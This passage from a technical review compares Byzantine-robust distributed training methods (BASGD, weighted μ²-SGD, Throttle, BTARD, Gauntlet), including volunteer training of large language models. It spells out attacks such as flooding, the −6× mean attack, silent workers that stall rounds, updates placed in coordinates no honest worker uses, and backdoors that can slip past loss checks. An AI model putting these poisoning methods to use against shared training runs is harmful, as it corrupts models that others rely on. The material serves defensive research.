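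*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* criticises BASGD as sensitive to slow workers. Yang and Li tested this with ten buffers and three workers that took ten times as long as the others. With the reassignment timer set to 0.01 seconds, the server kept emptying the buffers before they filled, and the model hardly changed. At 100 seconds, reassignment came too late to help. A wide range of settings worked, from 0.1 to 10 seconds, and the momentum version of BASGD then did better than synchronous training.

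### Convergence with and without momentum

For nonconvex losses, Yang and Li prove that BASGD converges at a rate of 1/√T to an error floor. They assume that the norm of the true gradient is at most some constant G and that staleness is at most τ_max. They count workers with longer delays as Byzantine.

The floor is far too high to be useful. For a model with d parameters, the noise and heterogeneity terms are proportional to d, and the staleness term to d^(3/2). The noise term is of order Gdσ, which exceeds G² unless σ is below G/d. The theorem already assumes that the squared gradient norm is at most G², so a floor above G² adds no information. ResNet-20, the network used in the experiments, has about 270,000 parameters, so σ would have to be below about G/270,000.

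A different argument avoids the factor d. Yang and Li require two properties of the robust rule. Adding the same vector to every buffer must shift the output by that vector, and each coordinate of the output must lie between the (b + 1)th smallest and the (b + 1)th largest buffer value. By the first property, subtracting the true gradient from every buffer turns the output into its error. By the second, the error on each coordinate is at most the largest error among the honest buffers, so its square is at most the sum of their squared errors. Summing over coordinates, the squared error of the output is at most the sum of the squared errors of the B − b honest buffers. With five buffers and two Byzantine workers, that is three times the average squared error of an honest buffer, whatever the number of parameters.

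In the momentum version, BASGDm, workers send momentum vectors instead of gradients, and the server works as before. If all workers draw from the same data and γ and the momentum weight are chosen suitably, the error floor disappears. In terms of κ, the largest term in the bound is

4√(Δ₀L(1 + 2κ)[σ² + 8(1 + 2κ)(τ_max + 1)²G²]/T),

and the others shrink faster. As in synchronous training, the floor disappears because the weight on each new gradient, here γL, shrinks with the step size.

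Staleness affects the bound more than it does in plain asynchronous training, where it appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/T. With σ² = 16, G = 1 and κ = 0, the bracket is 24 without staleness and 816 for τ_max = 9, so the same guarantee requires 34 times as many updates. Yang and Li think some increase is reasonable, because delays give attackers more opportunity, but they don't know whether it has to be this large. They also leave open how to remove the floor when workers hold different data, where momentum doesn't help.

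### Tests against Kardam

Yang and Li trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers and random delays, the setup in which Kardam rejected honest and Byzantine gradients at the same rate. Without an attack, BASGD was slightly less accurate than plain asynchronous training, and its accuracy fell as the number of buffers grew, probably because it made fewer updates. Training ran for 160 passes over the data, which take about 320,000 gradients. Plain asynchronous training makes an update with each gradient, while BASGD with ten buffers makes at most 32,000 updates in total.

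Buffering added little training time. The 160 passes took 1,172 seconds with plain asynchronous training and 1,191 seconds with ten-buffer BASGDm using the trimmed mean. With the geometric median they took 1,287 seconds, still less than with Kardam.

The tests under attack used either three Byzantine workers with ten buffers or six with fifteen. When attackers added random noise to their gradients or sent −10g, BASGD did much better than Kardam, which lost accuracy even under the noise. Two stronger attacks used the honest workers' latest gradients. Attackers either sent −6 times the honest mean or shifted the mean by a fraction of the honest standard deviation to stay within the honest spread. BASGDm clearly beat BASGD and Kardam against these attacks, except for the small shift with three attackers, where all methods did about equally well.

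That exception is poor evidence about the methods, because the attack was very weak. Its formula calculates the size of the shift from the numbers of workers and attackers, which gives about 0.05 standard deviations for three attackers among 30 workers and about 0.21 for six. But the robust rule compares buffers, and six attackers can corrupt six of the fifteen. Applied to buffers, the same formula gives 0.76 standard deviations of the honest buffer averages. An attacker that took the buffers into account could have shifted its messages further, so these results may overstate BASGDm's robustness to this attack.

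Yang and Li also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, with three Byzantine workers and fifteen buffers. BASGDm beat Kardam under every attack and with every robust rule they tried. With the trimmed mean, BASGD without momentum did slightly worse than Kardam under the two stronger attacks.

The BASGD experiments did not test Zeno++ or Sageflow, because BASGD's setting allows no data on the server. They therefore don't show how much accuracy a server loses by using buffers instead of trusted data.

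### Counting reports instead of workers

BASGD limits attackers by the number of buffers they can reach, however often they report. In *Weight for Robustness*, Dahan and Levy (2025) argue that an asynchronous system should count reports instead, since fast workers contribute more to training than slow ones. They assume that at every point during training, Byzantine workers have sent at most a fraction φ < 1/2 of all reports so far.

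This assumption can be stronger or weaker than assuming an honest majority of workers. Suppose 2 of 10 workers are hostile and report eight times as fast as the others. They send 16 reports for every 8 honest ones, so 20% of the workers supply two thirds of the reports, and the assumption fails. It holds only if the two report less than four times as fast as the rest. But if six of the ten workers are hostile and report half as often as the other four, they supply 3 of every 7 reports, or 43%, which the assumption allows even though most workers are hostile.

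Because the condition must hold "at every point", the first report has to come from an honest worker, and attackers must not be ahead at any later time, even if honest workers would catch up by the end.

In asynchronous robust μ²-SGD, the server stores each worker's latest message and counts how many messages each worker has sent. When a message arrives, the server replaces the sender's old one, raises the sender's count by one, applies a robust rule to all n stored messages and updates the model. The rule gives each message a weight equal to its sender's count. The server has no buffers to fill, so every message leads to an update.

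### Weighted robustness and trimming

Dahan and Levy add weights to both sides of the robustness inequality. Let worker i have message wᵢ and count sᵢ. The weighted honest mean is the sum of sᵢwᵢ over the honest workers, divided by the sum of their counts. The weighted honest spread is the weighted average of their messages' squared distances from this mean. A rule is weighted robust with coefficient c if its expected squared error is at most c times that spread whenever Byzantine workers hold at most a share φ of the total weight. If all counts are equal, this is the ordinary definition.

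Weighting each worker's latest value by the number of reports it has sent can make an ordinary median work in this setting. Suppose three honest workers have sent 10, 10 and 1 reports, and their latest values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A Byzantine worker has sent 8 reports, most recently −50. The total weight is 29. The weighted median is the value at which the running total of weights, counted from the lowest value, first passes half of this, or 14.5. The value −50 brings the total to 8 and 0.9 brings it to 18, so the weighted median is 0.9, compared with a weighted mean of 0.957 for the honest workers.

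A second step, called ω-CTMA, reduces the remaining error by averaging the messages close to the weighted median:

1. Take the output of a weighted robust rule as an anchor.
2. Sort all messages by their distance from the anchor.
3. Starting with the nearest, keep messages until their weight reaches a share 1 − φ of the total. If the last message would exceed this, count only part of its weight.
4. Return the weighted average of what is left.

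For φ = 0.3, the step in the example keeps a weight of 0.7 × 29 = 20.3. This weight covers the values 0.9 and 1.0 in full and 1.1 with a weight of 0.3. Their average is 0.952, so the error falls from 0.057 to 0.005.

The weighted median alone has a proven coefficient of (1 + φ/(1 − 2φ))², which stays above 1 even when very few reports are hostile. With trimming, the proven coefficient is 60φ(1 + c), where c is the coefficient of the anchor, so it shrinks in proportion to φ. For φ = 0.1 it is about 13.6, compared with 1.27 for the median alone. Trimming lowers the proven coefficient only if less than about 0.8% of reports are hostile, though the example suggests that it also helps when the percentage is much higher.

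### Momentum over a worker's whole history

The weights match the accuracy of the messages. An honest worker updates its momentum by

m ← g(x) + (1 − 1/s)(m − g(x_previous)),

where s is its number of reports and both gradients use the same new training example. Byz-VR-DM21 uses the same kind of correction, but with a fixed weight. Here the weight 1/s makes m an average over everything the worker has computed, and the noise variance of m falls like 1/s.

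In the example, the three honest workers have sent 10, 10 and 1 gradients, so if a single gradient has variance 1, their messages have variances 0.1, 0.1 and 1. An equal average of the three messages has a variance of 1.2/9, or about 0.13. Weighting the messages by their counts reduces this to 1/21, or about 0.05, the same variance as if one machine had computed and averaged all 21 gradients.

The correction works only if the model changes slowly between a worker's reports, so the server sends out a running average of all the models so far, with more weight on recent ones. If the models lie within a region of diameter D, update t moves this average by at most about 2D/t, which is 0.2% of D at update 1,000.

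### The convex rate

Dahan and Levy prove convergence for convex losses on a bounded region when all honest workers draw from the same data. After T reports, the expected gap between the loss of the final model and the lowest loss in the region is at most of order

(G*D + LD²τ̄√(1 + c))/T + Dσ̃√(1 + cn)/√T.

Here G* is the length of the gradient at the best model, which is zero unless that model lies on the edge of the region, and τ̄ is the largest staleness among the workers, averaged over the run. The modified noise σ̃² is 2σ² + 32D²K²σ_L², where σ_L measures how differently the gradients of single examples change as the model moves, and is at most L.

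The bound has no error floor, and without Byzantine reports it matches the best possible rate for asynchronous training. The staleness term shrinks like 1/T and soon becomes negligible. The 2023 theorem for BASGDm with identically distributed data gives a bound that vanishes with more data and does not depend on the number of parameters. It bounds the gradient instead of the loss, as is usual for nonconvex problems. This contradicts Dahan and Levy's claim that the bounds for all earlier asynchronous methods, including BASGDm, depend on the number of parameters and do not vanish with more data.

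A method benefits from having many workers only if c is well below 1, which is why the trimming step matters to the theory. If c is about 1, as for the weighted median, the noise term is of order Dσ̃√(n/T), and a single honest worker training alone on its own T/n reports would do as well, up to constants.

Each worker's longest delay can be at most K times its shortest. Delays may differ by any amount between workers, so a slow but steady machine does no harm here. But with σ = σ_L = D = 1, raising K from 1 to 10 increases σ̃² from 34 to about 3,200, and the number of reports needed grows by the same factor of 94. A phone that sometimes goes offline for hours would make K very large.

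Dahan and Levy do not prove convergence for nonconvex losses, so their theorem does not cover neural networks. The definition of weighted robustness still applies to them, but the rest is left to future work. In their conclusion, they also mention the difficulty of using ordinary momentum, whose error does not shrink as the total number of reports grows.

The method uses more server memory and computation than BASGD because it stores n vectors instead of B and applies the robust rule after every report. In a run like Yang and Li's, with 30 workers and 320,000 gradients, it would combine 30 vectors 320,000 times, while BASGD with ten buffers would combine ten vectors at most 32,000 times.

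### Tests with fast and slow workers

Dahan and Levy trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, 8 of them Byzantine. Within the honest and Byzantine groups, a worker's chance of being the next to report was proportional to the square of its number, so the fastest of the nine honest workers sent about 28% of the honest reports and the slowest about 0.4%. In one test, the attackers trained on false labels and supplied 30% of all reports. In the other, they reversed the signs of their messages and supplied 40%. In both tests, the weighted versions of the coordinate-wise and geometric medians reached higher accuracy than the unweighted ones.

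This setup favours weighting, because the attackers make up 47% of the workers but send only 30% or 40% of the reports. For the unweighted rules, the lower bound on κ is 8/(17 − 16) = 8. The same argument with weights gives φ/(1 − 2φ), which is 0.75 for the false labels and 2 for the reversed signs. An unweighted rule should do better against a few attackers that report very often, because it counts each worker once, however fast the worker is. Some of the other tests on handwritten digits included one very fast Byzantine worker, but they compared only weighted rules.

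In tests with nine workers, adding the trimming step improved accuracy in several settings. With four of the nine workers Byzantine, ordinary momentum gave about the same accuracy as corrected momentum. Plain gradients generally did worse. Remembering past gradients clearly helps, but these experiments give no reason to prefer corrected momentum, which is more complicated and takes two gradient computations per report.

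The experiments also used a fixed weight of 0.25 on new gradients instead of 1/s. Each message averages over roughly the last four gradients, so a worker's message is about as noisy after 1,000 reports as after 20. The theoretical reason for weighting by counts no longer applies, so the advantage of the weighted rules must come from something else. Fast workers' messages are fresher, and the weights reduce the influence of attackers that report less often than honest workers.

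Dahan and Levy warn that attackers can do considerably more damage by sending their reports in bursts, partly because honest updates then arrive with longer delays. Giving more weight to workers that report often also lets an attacker gain influence by reporting faster. Throttle, the method of Otsuka and colleagues, instead gives faster workers less weight.

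## Throttle and limiting workers that report too often

Unlike the μ²-SGD method of Dahan and Levy, Throttle does not need to assume that attackers send less than half of all reports. It uses the extra reports of fast workers, but each further report from the same worker counts for less. Otsuka and colleagues divide training into rounds:

1. The server sends the same model to all n workers.
2. When a worker's first report of the round arrives, the server limits it with a robust rule and applies it with step size γ/n. It then sends the worker the new model, and the worker starts again at once.
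3. The server applies further reports from the same worker with step sizes γ/q, γ/q², γ/q³ and so on, where q > 1. It shortens any of these reports that are longer than a limit λ.
4. Once every worker has reported at least once, the server ends the round. It cancels the gradients that workers are still computing and starts the next round from the current model.

Honest workers compute their first reports at the same model, so these reports make up one synchronous step. Later reports add asynchronous steps while the server waits for the slowest worker.

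### A robust rule for one gradient at a time

The server applies first reports as they arrive, so it cannot use their median, which is known only at the end of the round. It needs a rule that computes each report's contribution separately. As explained in the section on Kardam, no fixed function of a single gradient is enough, so Throttle uses a function that also depends on information from the previous round.

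Centered clipping, a rule by Karimireddy and colleagues, has the right form. It starts from an anchor v, such as the previous aggregate, and returns

v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) × min(1, r/‖gᵢ − v‖).

The server counts a report in full if it is within distance r of the anchor v, and pulls a more distant one back to distance r. Suppose v = 1, r = 0.5 and the reports are 0.9, 1.2 and −50. The first two stay the same and −50 becomes 0.5, so the average is 0.87, compared with an honest mean of 1.05. The server can add the three contributions in any order.

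Karimireddy and colleagues proved that one such step is robust if the anchor is already close to the honest mean. Their theorem covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, and at 10% it allows a squared error of 400 times the mean squared distance between honest messages. Otsuka and colleagues analyse a simpler rule that replaces distant reports with the anchor instead of pulling them closer. Their bound holds for any Byzantine minority and limits the squared error to 10δV², where δ is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine and V² bounds the honest messages' mean squared distance from the anchor. With 20% Byzantine workers, the limit is 2V². However, the server has to know V to set the cutoff.

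### The cap on one worker's weight

However many reports a worker sends in a round, their total weight stays below

1/n + 1/q + 1/q² + … = 1/n + 1/(q − 1).

For 25 workers, a single report has a weight of 0.04, and the cap is 0.14 at q = 11 and 2.04 at q = 1.5. A flooding worker can therefore have 3.5 times the weight of a worker that reports once when q = 11, or 51 times when q = 1.5.

Most of the extra weight comes from the first few repeats. At q = 1.5, a worker's second report has a weight of 0.67, about 17 times that of its first. The weights don't fall below 0.04 until the ninth report. A second report weighs less than the first only if q is larger than n.

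A larger q limits attackers more tightly but wastes more of the fast workers' gradients. The table shows the summed weights for the earlier flooding example (10, 10 and 1 honest reports against 100 hostile ones), counting a full step of size γ as 1.

| q | Cap on one worker | Honest weight in ten seconds | Byzantine share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous training | none | 21 | 83% |
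| 1.1 | 10.25 | 12.3 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.6 | 33% |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Synchronous training | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |

At q = 1.5, honest workers make about six times as much progress as in synchronous training, and the attacker's share rises from a quarter to a third. At q = 11, most of the speed advantage is gone.

The cap applies to each identity, so an attacker that poses as ten workers gets ten times the weight. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to prevent this.

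### The convergence theorem

The theorem assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data and that no honest stochastic gradient is longer than G. The server sets λ = G, so it never shortens an honest report. Let W be the total weight of all steps, counting the first reports of a round together as 1, and let θ be the number of rounds divided by W. Up to constant factors, the expected squared gradient norm is at most

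√(LΔ₀σ²(1 − θ + θ/(n − b))/W)
+ (LΔ₀/W)^(2/3) × [(1 − θ)((n − 1)²G² + κσ² + H)]^(1/3)
+ LΔ₀/W
+ θ(κσ² + H), where H = G²b²/(q − 1)².

The last line is the error floor. Its κσ² part is the usual floor of robust aggregation without momentum, and H comes from repeated hostile reports.

As q goes to infinity, repeated reports lose all weight, so H vanishes and θ becomes 1. The bound is then the standard one for synchronous robust training, with W equal to the number of rounds. If there are no attackers and q approaches 1, the floor disappears and the bound is close to a bound that *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) gives for ordinary asynchronous training.

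That bound depends on the number of workers but not on their delays. Mishchenko and colleagues give the example of one worker that needs a microsecond per gradient and another that needs a second. The slow worker's gradients are a million updates old, but 99.9999% of steps use fresh ones. Their proof compares the real model with a virtual one that applies each gradient as soon as the worker starts computing it. The two models differ only by the gradients still being computed, at most n − 1 of them, however long each takes.

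If some workers are hostile, the virtual model could consist mostly of their updates. Otsuka and colleagues therefore add another virtual model that replaces hostile gradients with honest ones. The repeated reports of b Byzantine workers together weigh at most b/(q − 1) per round, and a clipped hostile report differs from an honest gradient by at most 2G. These reports can thus push the two virtual models at most 2γGb/(q − 1) apart in a round. H is the square of this distance, apart from constants and the step size.

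H does not depend on how many reports the attackers send, so the theorem holds without a limit on flooding. H also remains when honest gradients are exact, so momentum alone can't remove it.

The constants make the floor too high to be useful for small q. The theorem already assumes that the squared gradient norm is at most G², so a floor above G² adds no information. In the proof's final inequality, θH is multiplied by 34. A round has a total weight of at most 1 + n/(q − 1), which limits how small θ can be. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the floor is therefore at least 67G² at q = 1.5 and 2.4G² at q = 11. It drops below G² only for q above about 20, where Throttle is close to synchronous training.

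The damage can be much smaller than the theorem allows. In the flooding example at q = 1.5, the attacker has a weight of 2.25 and the honest workers 4.6. If every hostile report has norm G and points uphill, training stalls when the true gradient's norm falls to about G/2, or a squared norm of about G²/4.

### Handwritten digits with up to 94% hostile reports

Otsuka and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and compared Throttle with Kardam, BASGD, BASGDm and μ²-SGD. The main text gives 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. The appendix gives 20 with 5 Byzantine, which fits its treatment of 16,000 honest updates as 800 synchronous rounds, or 20 updates per round. All workers had the same data, and Throttle used q = 1.1 or 1.5.

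Without an attack, Throttle, BASGDm and μ²-SGD all reached about 99% accuracy, while Kardam reached 70.3% with the best of three step sizes. The flooding attackers sent vectors of length 10, either repeating the same vector or choosing a new random direction each time. They supplied 33%, 60%, 83% or 94% of all reports, so at the highest rate there were 15 hostile reports for every honest one.

Throttle maintained high accuracy at all four rates. It did better than BASGDm when attackers repeated the same vector, and better than μ²-SGD with the geometric median under flooding generally. The three higher rates violate the assumption behind μ²-SGD, whose weights then give the attackers most of the influence. If honest worker i sends i reports per round, for i from 1 to 15, and hostile reports make up 94% of the total, Throttle gives the hostile reports about 29% of the weight at q = 1.5 and 43%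 at q = 1.1.

The comparison puts BASGDm at a disadvantage. It had 11 buffers, the fewest it can use against five attackers, which makes the lower bound on κ equal to 5. With one buffer for each of 20 workers, the bound would be 0.5, though updates would be less frequent.

Throttle's settings also left a weakness that these attacks did not exploit. The clipping radius for first reports was 100, so the server applied flood vectors of length 10 in full. A Byzantine worker whose first report had length 100 could have moved the model by 5γ. The server clipped repeated reports to length 1, so all of a worker's repeated reports at q = 1.5 could together move the model by only 2γ.

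Otsuka and colleagues also tested four standard attacks, with one report in three hostile. Throttle failed under one of them, Empire, in which attackers send −6 times the mean of the latest honest updates. Throttle reached 59.6% and 61.5% accuracy in its two settings, compared with 96.0% for BASGDm and 94.0% for μ²-SGD with the geometric median. The attack comes from *Fall of Empires* by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), which noted that an aggregate can be close to the honest mean and still point in the wrong direction.

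A likely reason for the failure is that clipping limits a report's length but not how closely it aligns with the true gradient. Suppose the true gradient has length 0.2 and the noise in each stochastic gradient has length 1. After clipping to length 1, an honest report contributes about 0.2 in the right direction. Averaging 15 honest reports reduces the noise to about 0.26 and gives a mean of length 0.33. Multiplying that mean by −6 and clipping the result to length 1 produces a report that contributes 0.6 in the wrong direction, so one hostile report cancels three honest ones. Even if all 20 workers reached the cap, honest reports would outnumber hostile ones only three to one.

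Reversing a single noisy gradient does less harm, because most of the gradient's length after clipping is noise. This would explain why Throttle coped with an attack that sends −10g.

Otsuka and colleagues expect momentum and a better clipping radius to narrow the gap, since both of the better methods used momentum. The two changes would have to be made together, because momentum shortens honest messages by removing noise, and hostile messages can stay at full length unless the clipping radius λ shrinks too. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce their clipping radius in this way. But in asynchronous training, momentum also accumulates stale gradients, and Throttle's theorem does not cover momentum.

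### Speed without attackers

In a least-squares problem with 40 honest workers, Otsuka and colleagues gave every method 32,000 gradients, counting those that Throttle cancels. They switched off clipping and replaced the robust rules with averaging. The table shows how far the loss remained above its minimum near the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Tuned step size | Remaining gap |
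|---|---|---|
| Throttle, q = 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.0000026 |
| Throttle, q = 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.0000071 |
| Plain asynchronous training | 0.5 | 0.00014 |
| Synchronous training | 0.2 | 0.0035 |
| BASGDm | 5.0 | 0.0070 |
| BASGD | 5.0 | 0.0089 |
| μ²-SGD | 0.125 | 0.018 |

Throttle's gap was 19 to 54 times smaller than that of plain asynchronous training. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to the larger step size that Throttle tolerates. The main text ranks q = 1.1 ahead of q = 1.5. These averages show the opposite order, but the runs with q = 1.1 varied too much to tell which is better.

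Another test added a worker that slept for 100 times its computing time after every gradient, with little effect on Throttle's progress per gradient. But this worker still sent 1.7% of all reports, compared with 2.5% for an equal share, so it was only about a third slower than the rest. If a worker were really 100 times slower, each of the others would send about 100 reports per round, and at q = 1.5 nearly all of those reports would have almost no weight.

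These tests also gave all workers the same data. When the data differ, fast workers pull the model towards the solution that best fits their own data. Mahran, Maranjyan and Richtárik (2026), in *Rescaled Asynchronous SGD*, prove that plain asynchronous training minimises an average in which each worker's loss is weighted by how often it reports. If a worker with the loss ½(x − 1)² reports ten times as often as one with ½(x + 1)², plain asynchronous training with small steps settles near 0.82 instead of 0. Throttle with q = 1.5 would settle near 0.66, because it reduces the fast worker's extra weight without removing it.

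Mahran and colleagues remove the bias by dividing a worker's step size by the number of reports it sends per cycle. Ten reports from one worker then count as much in total as a single report, but with less noise. Their theorem assumes honest workers with fixed computing times. An attacker could report slowly until the server has set its step size and then speed up. It could also send vectors of any length if the server doesn't clip them.

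### A worker that never reports

Throttle ends a round only when all n workers have reported, so a single Byzantine worker that sends nothing keeps the round open forever. This is an inference from the algorithm; the paper's appendix does not cover the case. With 25 workers and q = 1.5, the steps of the 24 honest workers then have a total weight of at most 49. An honest worker's weight falls to 0.0003 by its 21st report, and training stops whether or not the model has converged.

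This does not contradict the theorem. W stops growing when the weights vanish, so the bound stops shrinking too.

An attacker can do similar harm while appearing to be just a slow worker. If it reports once for every 100 reports from each honest worker, the 2,400 honest gradients in a round have a total weight of 49, about 2% of their weight in plain asynchronous training.

The server could prevent this by ending the round after n − b workers have reported. But up to b of those workers could be Byzantine, so n must be at least 3b + 1 to ensure that a majority of them are honest. With 25 workers, Throttle could then tolerate eight attackers instead of twelve. The server would also need a way to use honest first reports that arrive after the round ends.

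*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* proposes a similar method, Catalyst. Its server updates the model once 2b + 1 workers have answered, using the largest group of similar reports. The server groups a late report with the earlier ones and uses it in the next update if it falls in the largest group. The paper gives 2b + 1 as the minimum number of workers, but with exactly that many, one silent worker would stop Catalyst as well. It too needs at least 3b + 1 workers to keep running when all b Byzantine workers stay silent.

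## Volunteer training of language models

The workers in the experiments so far belonged to the researchers, who also decided which ones would attack. Several projects have trained language models on strangers' computers, some of whose owners volunteer while others earn cryptocurrency. Their internet connections are too slow to exchange full gradients at every step, so large runs depend on local steps, compression or stale updates.

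*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gauntlet, a system that scores and pays contributors, and describes its use in training a small model called Templar-1B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run with the same system. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) improved an existing model by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. Anyone with suitable hardware could join any of the three runs.

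| Run | Parameters | Contributors | Training data | What a worker sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 15 used per round | 100 to 200 billion tokens | a compressed gradient |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 18 named | 285,000 maths and coding tasks | generated answers |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | at least 70, with 16.9 used per round on average | 1.1 trillion tokens | the compressed result of 30 local steps |

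(Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes.)

A system open to strangers can limit how much one contribution moves the model, measure whether the contribution lowers the loss, or repeat some of the work to see whether the worker did it.

### Recomputing gradients in BTARD

BTARD, by Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combines limits on contributions with repeated work. It has no trusted server, and all workers can read all the training data. Each worker draws its batch with a publicly known random seed, so anyone can recompute its gradient. A step works as follows:

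1. Each worker computes a gradient and publishes a hash of it, a short code that changes if the gradient changes.
2. The workers divide the gradient vector into n parts. Each worker collects one part from everybody, combines the n versions with centered clipping and sends back the result.
3. The workers jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict. It selects m validators and a worker for each to check.
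4. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own. If the two differ, it accuses the target. Everyone then recomputes the disputed gradient, and they ban either the accused worker or the false accuser.

A further test, along a random direction, catches workers that combine their part of the vector incorrectly. If a worker refuses to send data, any other worker can remove it by agreeing to leave as well. Byzantine workers gain nothing by abusing this rule, because using it to remove an honest worker reduces their share of the workers, for example from 7 of 16 to 6 of 14.

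Attackers must commit to a gradient before they know whether anyone will check it. If 7 of 16 workers attack at every step, there is one check per step, and Byzantine validators never accuse anyone, honest validators need about 37 steps on average to catch all seven. Clipping limits the damage the attackers do before they are caught.

Because bans are permanent, the convergence bound has no error floor. For nonconvex losses and noise without very heavy tails, the number of steps needed to bring the expected squared gradient norm down to ε² is at most of order

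LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²).

Only the last term depends on the attackers, and it grows more slowly than the second term as ε shrinks. In the example with 16 workers, the last term is smaller than the second when ε² is below about LΔ₀/1,800. The theorem requires an honest majority and the same data for every worker.

Gorbunov and colleagues also tested BTARD against attacks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, 7 of them Byzantine. The Byzantine workers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked until they were banned, usually within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from every attack except small shifts that stayed within the spread of honest gradients. Recovering from those required two validators, or an eighth of all computation. Robust aggregation rules on a trusted server, without bans, failed under most of the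 attacks.

They then trained ALBERT-large, an early language model, on 16 machines with 7 attackers. Training recovered again, but they left the small shifts out of this test because the attackers would have needed an extra exchange of gradients at each step.

BTARD doesn't suit slow connections because workers exchange full gradients at every step. Checking would also take a lot of computation if workers took many local steps between exchanges. To verify one contribution to Covenant-72B this way, a validator would have to repeat 20 minutes of work on eight of the fastest graphics processors.

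### One contribution to Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a training method from Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. It combines local steps with Top-k and error feedback. A contribution goes through these stages:

1. The worker starts from the shared model and takes K = 30 local steps in a fixed window of 20 minutes. Each step uses 192 texts of 2,048 tokens, so one contribution covers about 11.8 million tokens.
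2. It computes the difference between the initial and final models and adds 95% of what its earlier messages left out.
3. From every block of 4,096 values it keeps the 64 largest, and stores each one in 2 bits plus 12 bits for its position. It saves the rest for the next round.
4. It uploads the message to cloud storage, where everyone can read it.
5. A validator chooses at most 20 messages. All workers download and average them, and each updates its own copy of the model.

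The message contains about 1.1 billion values and takes up 2 gigabytes, whereas the full difference would take up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per value. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, so the processors were computing about 94% of the time.

The stated connection limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads do not fit the reported time. At those speeds, uploading one message would take 143 seconds and downloading 19 others would take about ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second.

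Compression this strong reduces accuracy only slightly. Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 512 million parameters on eight honest workers, with 15 local steps per round. Sending 3% of the values gave a final loss of 2.70, compared with 2.69 for exchanging full gradients at every step. Each worker sent 2.8 gigabytes over the whole run instead of about 2,500.

The choice of values matters a great deal, however. When workers sent random coordinates instead of the largest ones, the loss rose to 2.98. Methods such as RoSDHB, whose robustness depends on a random mask, may have the same problem, although Sarfi and colleagues did not test a mask that all workers share.

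Top-k also makes it hard to use a robust rule. Each worker in Covenant-72B sends only about 1.6% of the coordinates, so unless the workers choose largely the same ones, the coordinate-wise median would nearly always be zero, as in Byz-VR-MARINA. The run therefore averages the messages, after scaling them relative to their median length so that no worker can dominate the average by sending a very long message.

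This scaling limits the norm of a hostile message but not which coordinates it changes. Nineteen honest workers send at most 19 × 64 = 1,216 values per block, so at least 70% of the coordinates receive no honest value in a given round. An attacker could put its whole message in those coordinates, where no other worker's values would offset it. The scaling has no convergence proof, and Lidin and colleagues report no tests of it against deliberate attackers.

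### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

The main protection in Covenant-72B is the choice of messages, which Gauntlet makes. Like Zeno, it measures how much a contribution lowers the loss. For a worker's message u, a validator computes

score = L(x) − L(x − βu),

where L is the loss on a small random batch and β is smaller than the actual step size. Scores vary greatly from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the workers it tests in the same round. It combines these rankings into a long-term rating, as in chess.

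A worker could try to get a good rating by copying another worker's message. Gauntlet therefore assigns each worker its own data and measures the score a second time on those data. An honest worker's message should lower the loss more on the worker's assigned data than on random data. A copied message comes from training on other data, so it is equally likely to do better on either. The validator keeps a running average μ, counting +1 when a worker's message does better on the assigned data and −1 when it does worse. A worker's final score is μ times its rating, so a copier's final score stays close to zero.

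The validator also runs quick checks on more workers, penalising messages that are missing, malformed or outside the upload window. In Templar-1B, each worker also sent two parameters from each part of its model, which the validator used to estimate how many updates the worker's copy was behind. A worker failed this check if its copy was more than about three updates behind.

A failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce a worker's score to less than a quarter of its previous value. The worker earns less and loses its place among the contributors once others score higher, but it is not banned. Covenant-72B averaged 24.4 active workers per round and usually had a replacement ready.

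Rejection also affects honest workers. Under the published update rule, a worker deletes values from its memory once it has sent them, whether or not the validator uses them. If the validator rejects them, the largest part of 20 minutes' work is lost, and only the unsent values carry over to the next round.

### What the loss test can miss

Unlike Zeno++, Gauntlet does not test every gradient before applying it. In Templar-1B, validators could test the loss of 5 workers per round while the model used messages from 15, so at least two thirds of those messages went without a loss test. A worker can build up a good rating, send a harmful message and have it averaged into the model before the worker's rating falls.

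Lidin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the 2025 paper, and also that the scores may never reveal some malicious behaviour. To address this, they scale all messages to the same length. They say this greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine workers in practice, but give no figures. Their simulations tested a worker that was three updates behind and one that processed twice as much data as the others. Gauntlet detected both, but neither was malicious.

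Like other tests on ordinary data, the loss test can miss backdoors. Gauntlet may be more exposed to backdoors than earlier systems because it lets workers change their training procedure, and a worker that trains on extra data can get a higher score. A validator therefore cannot treat every departure from the standard procedure as an attack.

The finished models performed well for their size and training data. Templar-1B scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a model the researchers trained conventionally for comparison. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6%, against 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. These results rule out serious damage to general ability but are weak evidence of robustness, because nobody knows whether a capable attacker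 took part.

### One contribution to INTELLECT-2

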